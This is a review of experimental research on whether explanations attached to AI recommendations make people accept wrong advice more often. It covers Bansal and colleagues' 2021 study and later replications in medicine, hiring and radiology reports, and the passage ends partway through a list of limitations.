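# Do AI explanations increase overreliance? The replication record

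## What overreliance is and how an explanation could change it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. It can happen wherever an AI advises and a person decides, such as when a judge rules on bail after seeing a model's estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend, or when a dermatologist decides whether to biopsy a skin lesion that a model has classified as malignant. The person adds something only by catching some of the AI's mistakes. Designers have hoped that explanations would help with that, because someone who can see the AI's reasons should notice when they make no sense. An explanation is anything that appears with a recommendation to show why the AI gave it, such as highlighted words, a list of the features that counted most, similar past cases, or a written argument.

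One well-known study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong. Researchers have since run experiments with other tasks, explanations and participants. Comparing the results takes care because the experiments do not all measure the same thing.

### The standard experiment

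A participant reads a case, for instance a book review, and judges whether it is positive or negative. The AI's answer appears next to the review. Some participants, chosen at random, also see an explanation, such as highlights on the words that pushed the AI towards its answer (a feature-based explanation). The participant decides and moves on to the next case. The experimenters know the correct answer to every case, and they often select the cases so that the AI errs on a fixed share of them.

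Many experiments add a step in which participants give their own answer before they see the recommendation and may revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers, of which 20 used this two-step procedure and four used the one-step version, some alongside the two-step one. The extra step lets researchers see whether the AI changed anyone's mind. But asking for people's own answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, the family of designs that make people think before they accept advice, so it may itself lower the overreliance that the experimenters want to measure.

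A person can accept a correct recommendation, reject a correct one, accept a wrong one or reject a wrong one. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows with a small calculation why the overall acceptance rate doesn't reveal either one. Suppose an AI is correct two thirds of the time and people accept two thirds of its recommendations. If they reject exactly the wrong ones, they score 100%. If all their rejections fall on correct ones, they score 33.3%. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in discrimination, which is how well people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

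### A worked example

Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations in a task with two possible answers, and 80 of them are correct. Without explanations, people accept 90% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation might raise these rates to 95% and 65%, while an informative one might change them to 95% and 35%. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation means giving the right answer, so accuracy is the number of correct recommendations people accept plus the number of wrong ones they reject, out of 100.

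| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 82% | 1.28 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Informative explanation | 76 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 89% | 2.03 |

The persuasive explanation improves accuracy even though overreliance grows from 50% to 65%, because people accept four more correct recommendations and only three more wrong ones. This result depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were correct only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 70% to 65%. Experimenters set the AI's error rate when they choose their cases, so they partly determine whether greater acceptance looks like a benefit. A gain in accuracy also doesn't reveal how people's behaviour changed. Schoeffer et al. show in *On the Interdependence of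 Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two interventions can produce the same gain, one by making people follow the AI more and the other by making them follow it less.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who watch for an AI's errors. For accepting advice, the measure is

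d′ = z(acceptance of correct advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice),

where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64. A person who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A companion measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it falls as people grow readier to accept anything. The persuasive explanation leaves d′ almost where it was and moves c from −0.64 to −1.02: more acceptance, no better discrimination. The informative explanation leaves c almost unchanged, at −0.63, and lifts d′ from 1.28 to 2.03.

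*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and the most accurate criterion depends on how common errors are. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, people with a d′ of 1.28 do best here by accepting about 96% of the correct recommendations and about 67% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 83%. The persuasive explanation brought people close to these rates, so their behavior was reasonable under that assumption. The same shift does harm when missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct recommendation, as with a missed cancer.

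An experiment on used-car prices comes close to the persuasive pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave advice that was correct for 75% of the listings, and half of the participants also saw its written explanations. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Mishra and colleagues detected no difference between the effects of explanations on acceptance of correct and wrong advice. The d′ calculated from these pooled rates rises from roughly 0.27 to 0.35. Both values are very low, which means participants could barely tell good advice from bad with or without an explanation.

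### How an explanation could help or mislead

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that most explanations would not improve an ideal reasoner's discrimination, because they derive from the case and the recommendation, which the reasoner already has. The argument does not apply to explanations that add outside information, such as how often the AI has been right on similar cases, and Guo and colleagues recommend designing explanations of this kind.

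People have limited time and patience, so an explanation can help them by lowering the verification cost, the effort needed to check a recommendation. A written argument that points to the decisive sentence in a long document lets a reader confirm or refute the advice in seconds, while a chart of feature weights may leave the reader to redo the whole task.

An explanation could also persuade people who don't check the advice. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners came to agree with a claim because someone had explained it, even when the explanation was wrong. People could likewise take an AI system's explanation as a sign that there are reasons for its advice. An explanation can persuade people and help them check the advice at the same time, so its net effect may depend on how easily they can check and how much they care to.

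### Rival ways of counting reliance

The simple overreliance rate counts people as overreliant even if they would have made the AI's mistake unaided, in which case the AI may not have influenced them. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced two measures that use only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people with a correct first answer keep it when the advice is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from the final decision when the first answer and the advice agree.

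Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged only the final decision against the advice, and ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two labelled every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Thirteen papers reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, and a reader needs both rates to judge how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

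Whether people look gullible or stubborn can depend on the measure. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, and looked at the cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed. When the AI was correct, people adopted its advice only 34% of the time. When their own answer was correct and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. By this measure, they look stubborn rather than gullible. They were still poor at discriminating between correct and wrong advice, as the two rates give a d′ of about 0.43. Where the datasets included conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or readiness to accept advice.

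*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several other standards for overreliance. Under one, reliance is excessive when the rate at which people accept the AI's suggestions exceeds the AI's accuracy. Under another, it is excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. In the worked example, people without explanations accept 82 recommendations from an AI that is correct 80 times, so they rely too much by the first standard but not by the second.

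Guo and colleagues measure how much each fault harms performance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. When they reanalysed the law-school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues had used, they found that participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination, so making people more sceptical across the board would have gained almost nothing.

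### What to compare an explanation with

An effect of explanations is always an effect relative to something, and experiments differ in what that is.

Some studies compare people who get advice and an explanation with people who work alone. This comparison measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, so it cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. It can also make the combination look better than it is. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people scored 51.1% unaided and 74.6% with AI help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. A group without AI is still useful because it shows how often people reach the AI's wrong answers by themselves. If unaided people would get 30% of those cases wrong, then only about 20 points of a 50% overreliance rate are due to the advice.

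To learn what an explanation adds, experimenters need an advice-only condition, in which people see the recommendation without an explanation. Explanations increase overreliance only if people who see them overrely more than people in this condition. Some experimenters also give the advice-only group a confidence score, such as "87% sure". Bansal and colleagues did so, reasoning that most models can produce such scores, that the scores tend to track the model's real chance of error, and that showing uncertainty can improve decisions. This is a harder test, because an explanation could help more than a bare recommendation but no more than a recommendation with a confidence score. The comparison group of Mishra and colleagues saw no confidence score, so a percentage beside the advice might have helped their participants as much as the written explanations did.

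### Replications, and three claims to keep apart

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. For the study by Bansal and colleagues, that would mean new crowd workers with the same reviews, highlights, bonus payments and feedback after each answer. If the effect didn't appear in a large enough sample, the first result was probably a fluke or much smaller than it looked. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task, explanation or population. The used-car experiment can serve as one. If a conceptual replication fails, the original result may still be sound but apply more narrowly than people thought. A successful one gives more evidence of how far the effect reaches than a direct replication could.

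It also matters which claim a replication tests, and here the literature is often loose. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to produce appropriate reliance, meaning acceptance of correct advice and rejection of wrong advice, and that many studies found them to make it worse. Those are different findings. At least three claims are in circulation:

- Explanations raise overreliance: people accept more wrong recommendations with them than without.
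- Explanations fail to reduce overreliance, which would also be true if they had no effect on it.
- Explanations fail to improve accuracy.

The claim about accuracy is separate from the other two. The persuasive explanation in the worked example raised both overreliance and accuracy. An explanation could also reduce overreliance without changing accuracy. If acceptance fell to 85% for correct recommendations and 30% for wrong ones, accuracy would stay at 82%.

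The claims also need different evidence. To show that explanations raise overreliance, an experiment has to find a difference in how people respond to wrong recommendations, which are usually the minority of cases. To show that explanations lack a particular effect, it has to be large enough to detect that effect. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw 16 listings, only about four of them with wrong advice. The data contradict the claim that explanations never improve accuracy, but the effect on overreliance remains uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on the odds of rejecting wrong advice runs from a 31% fall to a 20% rise, so the results are compatible with explanations somewhat increasing overreliance or slightly reducing it.

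## The original finding in three tasks

Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations came from tasks in which the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Bansal and colleagues listed eight such studies, on subjects from fake reviews to house prices. In all eight, explanations improved people's results, but the AI alone would have done better. Such gains can come from people following the AI more often. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed one of the eight studies, on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's predictions raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7.

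Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would still help if people couldn't improve their accuracy just by always agreeing with the AI. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant. People and the AI could then correct each other's mistakes and might reach complementary performance, doing better together than either would alone.

### The pilot and the main design

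The researchers began with a pilot in which 150 crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a simple statistical classifier. One group of 50 saw the classifier's answer and a confidence score. A second group also saw highlights on the words that counted most towards that answer, and a third saw highlights for both possible answers, in different colours. Neither kind of highlighting changed accuracy significantly. But people who saw highlights for the AI's answer alone did slightly better than the first group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This pattern was weaker in the group that saw highlights for both answers.

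The main experiment kept the beer reviews and added Amazon book reviews and multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. A more capable language model, RoBERTa, now gave the advice. Participants worked through 50 reviews or 20 law questions, and chance assigned them to one of these conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's answer with a confidence score (the advice-only condition)
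- the same, plus an explanation of the AI's top answer
- the same, plus explanations of its top two answers
- an adaptive version, which explained only the top answer when the AI was confident and the top two when it was not

For the reviews, a widely used method called LIME chose the words to highlight by estimating how much each contributed to the prediction. Pilot participants complained that the highlights didn't seem to match the classifier's behaviour, so the researchers added a second adaptive condition in which one of them hand-picked the most convincing phrase for each side.

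No method at the time could produce sensible explanations for the law questions, so a researcher wrote them all, shortening the preparation book's explanations for correct answers to at most two sentences and writing arguments of similar tone and length for the other answers. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants in the explanation conditions therefore read a human-written argument for it. The law task tested how people respond to such arguments more than to explanations an AI could generate in 2021.

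### Participants, pay and feedback

The paper's figure of 1,626 users is the number of people the researchers recruited: 566 for the beer reviews, 552 for the book reviews and 508 for the law questions. Recruits first had to label four of six practice reviews correctly or answer two practice law questions. The researchers also removed people who answered implausibly fast or, in the review tasks, gave every review the same label. About 84% of the recruits for the review tasks remained, which left around 100 people per condition. Berger and colleagues, who reused these data, count between 88 and 100 in each condition with AI advice.

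Bansal and colleagues report 100 people per condition for the law task too, but this doesn't fit their other figures. They write that 35% of the 508 recruits passed the screening and finished, which would leave about 178 people, or roughly 45 for each of the four conditions with advice. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or apply to a different group.

The pay scheme gave people a reason to look for the AI's mistakes. In the review tasks, they earned $0.50 for taking part, $0.05 for each correct answer and $0.25 for a final survey, plus a bonus of $0.50 if they scored above 90% or $1.00 if they scored above 95%. The AI scored 84%, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it. The incentive to disagree was weaker in the law task, which paid $0.30 for each correct answer and had bonuses starting at scores of 30%, 50% and 85%. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 65%, enough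 for the bonus at 50%.

After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could judge the AI from experience as well as from its explanations. Everyone in a task saw the cases in the same order. The experiment used the one-step procedure, with the recommendation on screen from the start.

### Explanations did not raise accuracy

People given AI advice with a confidence score outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone in all three tasks. In the beer task, people averaged 82% unaided and 89% with advice, while the AI scored 84%. The gain over unaided people was 2.2% for book reviews and 20.1% for law questions.

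Adding an explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy. In the beer task, people averaged 0.88 accuracy when they saw an explanation of the top answer and 0.89 when they saw confidence alone (p = .24). The adaptive explanations did no better than confidence alone in any task, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's highlights.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
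|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| AI accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Unaided accuracy in pilots | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy, top answer explained against confidence alone | no significant difference (p = .24) | no significant difference (p = .22) | no significant difference (p = .64) |
| Accuracy on wrong advice, same comparison | lower | 5% higher | lower |

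This part of the result is fairly solid, at least for the reviews. Scores in the beer task had standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06, and with about 90 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2.6 to +0.6 percentage points. The data therefore rule out all but a very small benefit from explaining the top answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate similar changes from the same data, −1 point for beer reviews and +1 point for book reviews.

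A larger share of participants still rated the AI's assistance useful when they saw the adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases than when they saw only a confidence score. The shares were 70% and 57% in the beer task, 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for law questions.

### The effect on wrong advice

The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews, so if people accepted its correct advice one percentage point more often, that would offset the loss in overall accuracy from accepting its wrong advice more than five points more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore split the results by whether the AI was correct.

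The claim that explanations increase overreliance comes from splitting the results by whether the AI was right. People who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did better on the cases the AI got right. On the cases it got wrong, they did worse in the beer and law tasks, but in the book task they did 5% better than people who saw only a confidence score. According to the abstract, which omits this exception, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

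Participants' accounts of their strategies suggest how highlights could have this effect. Of the 409 answers the researchers coded about how people had used the AI, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 described using them to skim the text. Skimming is risky when the highlights show only one side. In one book review, the AI wrongly predicted a positive verdict with 62.7% confidence, and the explanation highlighted a favourable sentence. A hurried reader could stop there and miss the negative ending. Hardly anyone in the law task reported checking the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the greater effort it took, an idea that later experiments tested.

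The paper does not test the split between correct and wrong advice for statistical significance. All its tests compare overall accuracy, as do the four hypotheses the researchers set out before the main study. They made their data public, but nobody appears to have published a test of the split.

A rough estimate of how much the difference could vary by chance assumes that people catch half of the AI's errors and that each decision is independent. Over eight wrong recommendations, the share that one person catches has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. For two groups of 90 people, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.18 × √(2/90), or about 0.026, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5 percentage points. If the 5% improvement in the book task is in percentage points, it is about equal to this margin. For the law questions, the margin is also about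 five points with 100 people per condition, but nearly eight with 45. Stable differences between people, such as some being more careful readers, would widen these margins.

The small number of mistakes also limits how far the result generalises. Each review task contained eight wrong recommendations, and every participant saw the same eight. Recruiting more people would have made the estimates for those reviews more precise, but it wouldn't have shown whether explanations have the same effect on other mistakes.

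The law task's questions have four options instead of two, so a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. The lower accuracy when the AI was wrong could therefore reflect greater overreliance, worse choices among the remaining answers, or both.

Still, the pattern is a reasonable hypothesis, because the researchers saw it in the pilot, then again in the beer task with a different classifier and in the law task with a different kind of explanation. But in the book review task, the only new one where accuracy on wrong advice measures overreliance directly, the effect was reversed.

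### Why the book reviews differed

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see. Most people working without the AI judged those reviews correctly, so participants who saw it fail on them may have learned to rely on it less. Participants' written answers fit this account. In the book task, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the law task. One of those in the book task said they stopped following its advice after two incorrect answers. A participant in the beer task, by contrast, got several reviews wrong alone and then "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI's name in the experiment).

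This explanation has two problems. First, the paper contradicts it elsewhere by describing the AI's errors as overlapping with people's errors much more in the book task than in the other two. If that is right, the AI's mistakes should have been harder to spot. Second, people who saw only a confidence score met the same mistakes and received the same feedback. Obvious errors could explain why everyone in the book task relied less on the AI, but they don't by themselves explain why people with explanations caught more errors than people without them.

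Another possibility is that highlights help people catch errors only when they contain information people had missed. In their reanalysis, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated how well an ideal reasoner could do with a participant's decision alone, and how much better with the explanation as well. In the two review tasks, nearly every type of explanation added almost nothing. The exception was highlighting the top answer in book reviews, the same condition in which people did better when the advice was wrong. This is weak evidence, because it is one match among eight combinations of task and explanation, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman don't make the connection themselves.

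### Two-sided and adaptive explanations

If one-sided explanations persuade people, also showing the case for the second answer should make them more cautious. Showing both sides did make people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. The adaptive version used this effect by showing both sides only for the half of the reviews on which the AI was least confident. In each review task, those 25 reviews included seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

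The adaptive version reduced agreement on low-confidence cases in all three tasks, compared with explaining only the top answer. In the beer task, it also improved accuracy when the advice was wrong, compared with explaining the top answer, and when the advice was correct, compared with explaining the top two. These differences were smaller in the other tasks, and the paper reports no significance tests for them either.

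Lower agreement with the AI didn't raise overall accuracy. Of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each task, the AI was still right about 18. If people disagreed with it 10 percentage points more often on all 25, they would on average catch 0.7 more mistakes but reject 1.8 more correct recommendations. Accuracy would improve only if the extra disagreement fell mainly on the seven reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that two-sided explanations may have made people suspicious of the AI without helping them find the right answer. On the 25 high-confidence reviews, the AI made only one mistake, and people had to find it while the explanations supported only the AI's recommendation.

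Explaining both answers in every beer review may even have made people less accurate. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that it lowered accuracy by two percentage points compared with showing confidence alone, with a 95% interval from −3 to −1. Bansal and colleagues had compared two-sided explanations only with one-sided ones and found no significant difference. The harm may be specific to the beer reviews or due to chance, because the new estimate is one of eight that Guo, Ustun and Hullman made for the review tasks, and the same type of explanation had no effect in the book task.

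### Reanalyses, but no direct replication

No direct replication of this experiment has turned up. Other researchers have used its data at least three times, each time to study something other than whether explanations increased overreliance.

Guo and colleagues, in their 2024 study of the law questions, confirmed that explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. Explanations also didn't significantly reduce reliance loss or discrimination loss. People relied on the AI too much in every condition, even when they saw only its answer and a confidence score.

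Berger and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern across 16 explanation conditions, eight of which used the beer and book reviews. This counts against a large and general effect. However, their estimates for these reviews are indirect because participants never gave a first answer of their own. Berger and colleagues had to use a separate unaided group to infer how often people would have disagreed with the AI.

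A direct replication could settle whether explanations increase overreliance in these tasks, but it would need about 200 people per condition, roughly twice as many as Bansal and colleagues had. A sample that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in overreliance, under the same simple assumptions as before and with eight wrong recommendations per person.

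## Tests in medicine and hiring

Bansal and colleagues studied crowd workers doing small paid tasks. A psychiatrist choosing a drug or a recruiter screening applicants has relevant training and more at stake, and might read an AI's reasons more critically. Several research teams have run experiments with such professionals, or with other people making the same kinds of decisions. All of these experiments are conceptual replications, because the task, the explanation and the participants all differ from those in the original study. They are also simulations, in which no patient's treatment or applicant's job depended on the answer.

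### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians in the United States, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Clinicians received the points for the experts' most common rating of the drug they picked.

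Each clinician worked through 17 cases, five of them without a recommendation. For the other 12, the researchers chose the recommendations, eight correct and four wrong, and made them look like a model's output. They told participants that each recommendation came from a different model so that nobody would form a general view of the AI's reliability.

The recommendations appeared in four versions. One had no explanation. In a placebo version, the only explanation was that the recommendation drew on the patient's diagnostic codes. This let the researchers separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. A feature-based version listed four aspects of the patient's history that had counted towards the recommendation. The last version gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

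| Version | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any recommendation. Of the four versions of wrong advice, only the feature-based one lowered scores significantly below that (p = .004). Jacobs and colleagues concluded that wrong recommendations can harm clinicians' decisions and that explanations are not enough to prevent this.

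The gap of 0.095 points combines the effect of a wrong recommendation with the effect of its explanation, so it doesn't show that the explanation made things worse. Wrong advice without an explanation already lowered the score by 0.059. The remaining 0.036 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the experiment was planned to detect effects at least twice that size. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the margin on this difference is roughly ±0.07, so the feature-based explanation could have lowered clinicians' scores by 0.10 points or raised them by 0.03. Scores were slightly higher with the other two explanations than with wrong advice alone, and the average across all three explanations was 0.300, almost exactly the score without an explanation.

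A later review overstates what Jacobs and colleagues found. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and listed the Jacobs study as one of three in which explanations led people to accept wrong advice more often than they did when advice came without explanations. But the only significant difference Jacobs and colleagues reported for explanations was in comparison with clinicians who received no advice.

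The scores are also an imperfect measure of overreliance, because a clinician choosing from 24 drugs could reject a wrong recommendation and still pick a poor drug. Most clinicians ignored the AI most of the time. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with or without recommendations. Those who received recommendations lost far more points by ignoring correct ones than by accepting wrong ones.

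### Explanations compared with advice alone

A larger experiment isolated the effect of explanations by comparing AI predictions with and without them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two cases unaided, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with image-based explanations (226 people).

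Jabbour and colleagues found that unaided clinicians made the correct judgment 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Accuracy on biased predictions was thus about two points higher with explanations, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Clinicians still did worse with the biased model than unaided, but explanations are unlikely to have made its effect much worse. The study measured accuracy and did not directly measure how often clinicians accepted the model's predictions, but it is still the best evidence from clinicians against a large increase in overreliance.

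It is surprising that the explanations didn't help more, since some of them revealed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps clinicians didn't look closely, or didn't recognise a highlighted patch of bone as a sign that the model was using the wrong evidence. A picture can show which area a model used without making clear why that matters. Explanations in words might do better, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) has since tested several formats of them with physicians.

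Experiments on hiring have found similar results. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), participants screened 16 two-page CVs for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants met the listed criteria, and 75% of the AI's recommendations were correct. Participants could only answer "suitable" or "unsuitable", so their errors after wrong advice directly measure overreliance.

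The team tested explanations on students in three of its five experiments. In the first of these, participants had 60 seconds per CV, and the explanation shaded words according to how much they affected the AI's advice. Some participants complained of time pressure, so the second experiment removed the limit. The third replaced the shading with a bar for each hiring criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. This should have made some mistakes obvious, because if every bar was green and the AI still rated the applicant unsuitable, the advice was probably wrong.

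The regression results that Cecil and colleagues published imply the following acceptance rates for a typical participant:

| Explanation | Participants with advice | Wrong advice accepted, without and with explanation | Correct advice accepted, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded words, 60 seconds | 214 | 41%, 35% | 81%, 80% |
| Shaded words, no time limit | 95 | 33%, 40% | 77%, 80% |
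| Bars for each criterion | 208 | 36%, 35% | 78%, 80% |

None of the differences between the groups with and without explanations is statistically significant. Overreliance fell in the first experiment, rose in the second and barely moved in the third. When the three effects are averaged and weighted by their precision, the odds of rejecting wrong advice are 7% higher with an explanation, with a 95% interval from 12% lower to 30% higher. At these levels of acceptance, that interval runs from a rise in overreliance of about three percentage points to a fall of about six. As in the diagnosis experiment, the data are compatible with a small effect in either direction but not with a large increase.

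The first hiring experiment also shows how easily the choice of comparison group can mislead. Students scored 70.6% without advice, 73.7% with unexplained advice and 74.4% with explained advice. Only the group with explanations did significantly better than the group without advice, but most of that improvement also appeared when the advice came without explanations.

In the third experiment, the bars made participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues suggest that people who spot a mistake more easily also feel surer about overruling it. But the bars hardly changed how often people overruled wrong advice, so some of the added confidence may have been among people who accepted it.

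### Advice without a known right answer

For many medical decisions, nobody can say which recommendations are wrong, so researchers can measure only how much advice changes people's decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 86 intensive-care doctors made one such decision, prescribing doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some without help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a list of the features that most influenced its suggestion.

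Without an explanation, the AI's suggestions changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres per hour, compared with what unaided doctors prescribed for the same patients. With an explanation, the change was 85 millilitres per hour. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. If the explanations themselves had been persuasive, doctors should have changed their doses more when they saw them. The doses varied widely, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest additional effect. The measure also counts changes both towards the AI's dose and away from it.

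Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the lack of an effect. The suggestion alone may have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or doctors facing one demanding case after another may have decided early on whether to use the explanations. Some doctors also commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. That gave them a reason to doubt the advice, which could have offset any persuasive effect on others.

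There was no relation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice. A survey of users would therefore not have shown whether the explanations influenced them.

### What clinical reviews count as success

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and lowered it in two. At least two of the five studies that found an improvement gave participants only correct advice: Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, and Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice*. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would also have made them more accurate,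 so these two studies provide no evidence about overreliance.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a clinician study in which explanations improved overall performance, defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. This combined score can rise even when overreliance also rises, as with the persuasive explanation in the worked example.

The medical literature on explanations is large, but most of the studies were not designed to test overreliance. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

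### Laypeople reading radiology reports

Explanations had their best result in an experiment with people who had no medical training. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang recruited 4,302 crowd workers in 2019 for *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025). Each worker read one sentence from a radiology report and decided whether it described a normal or an abnormal finding. One group had no AI, one saw a model's answer, and one saw the answer and the words that had influenced it most. For the sentence "The external canal is clear, and the tympanic membrane is normal", those words were "normal" and "clear". The researchers used two versions of the model, one correct on 89% of the sentences and the other on 70%.

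The results are based on the majority verdict of the three or more people who judged each sentence under the same conditions. Explanations raised the odds of a correct verdict by about half. They helped mainly with sentences that most people without AI had got wrong. On those sentences, explanations raised the share of correct verdicts from 76% to 89% when the AI was right, and from 25% to 50% when the AI was wrong too.

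The second result is the opposite of what one would expect if explanations increased overreliance. Genc and colleagues describe a possible cause. When the model was wrong, its explanation often listed words unrelated to a diagnosis, such as "left" or "canal", as signs of an abnormal finding. Readers needed no medical knowledge to see that these were bad reasons. Checking the advice took much less time than interpreting a highlighted region on an X-ray, which may be why seeing poor reasons helped laypeople but not the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

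Three features of the analysis limit how much it says about overreliance:

- Majority votes make differences look larger. If three people judge independently and each has a 33% chance of being right, their majority is right about 25% of the time, and at 50% it is right half the time. The jump from 25% to 50% could therefore reflect a rise of only 17 points for individuals.
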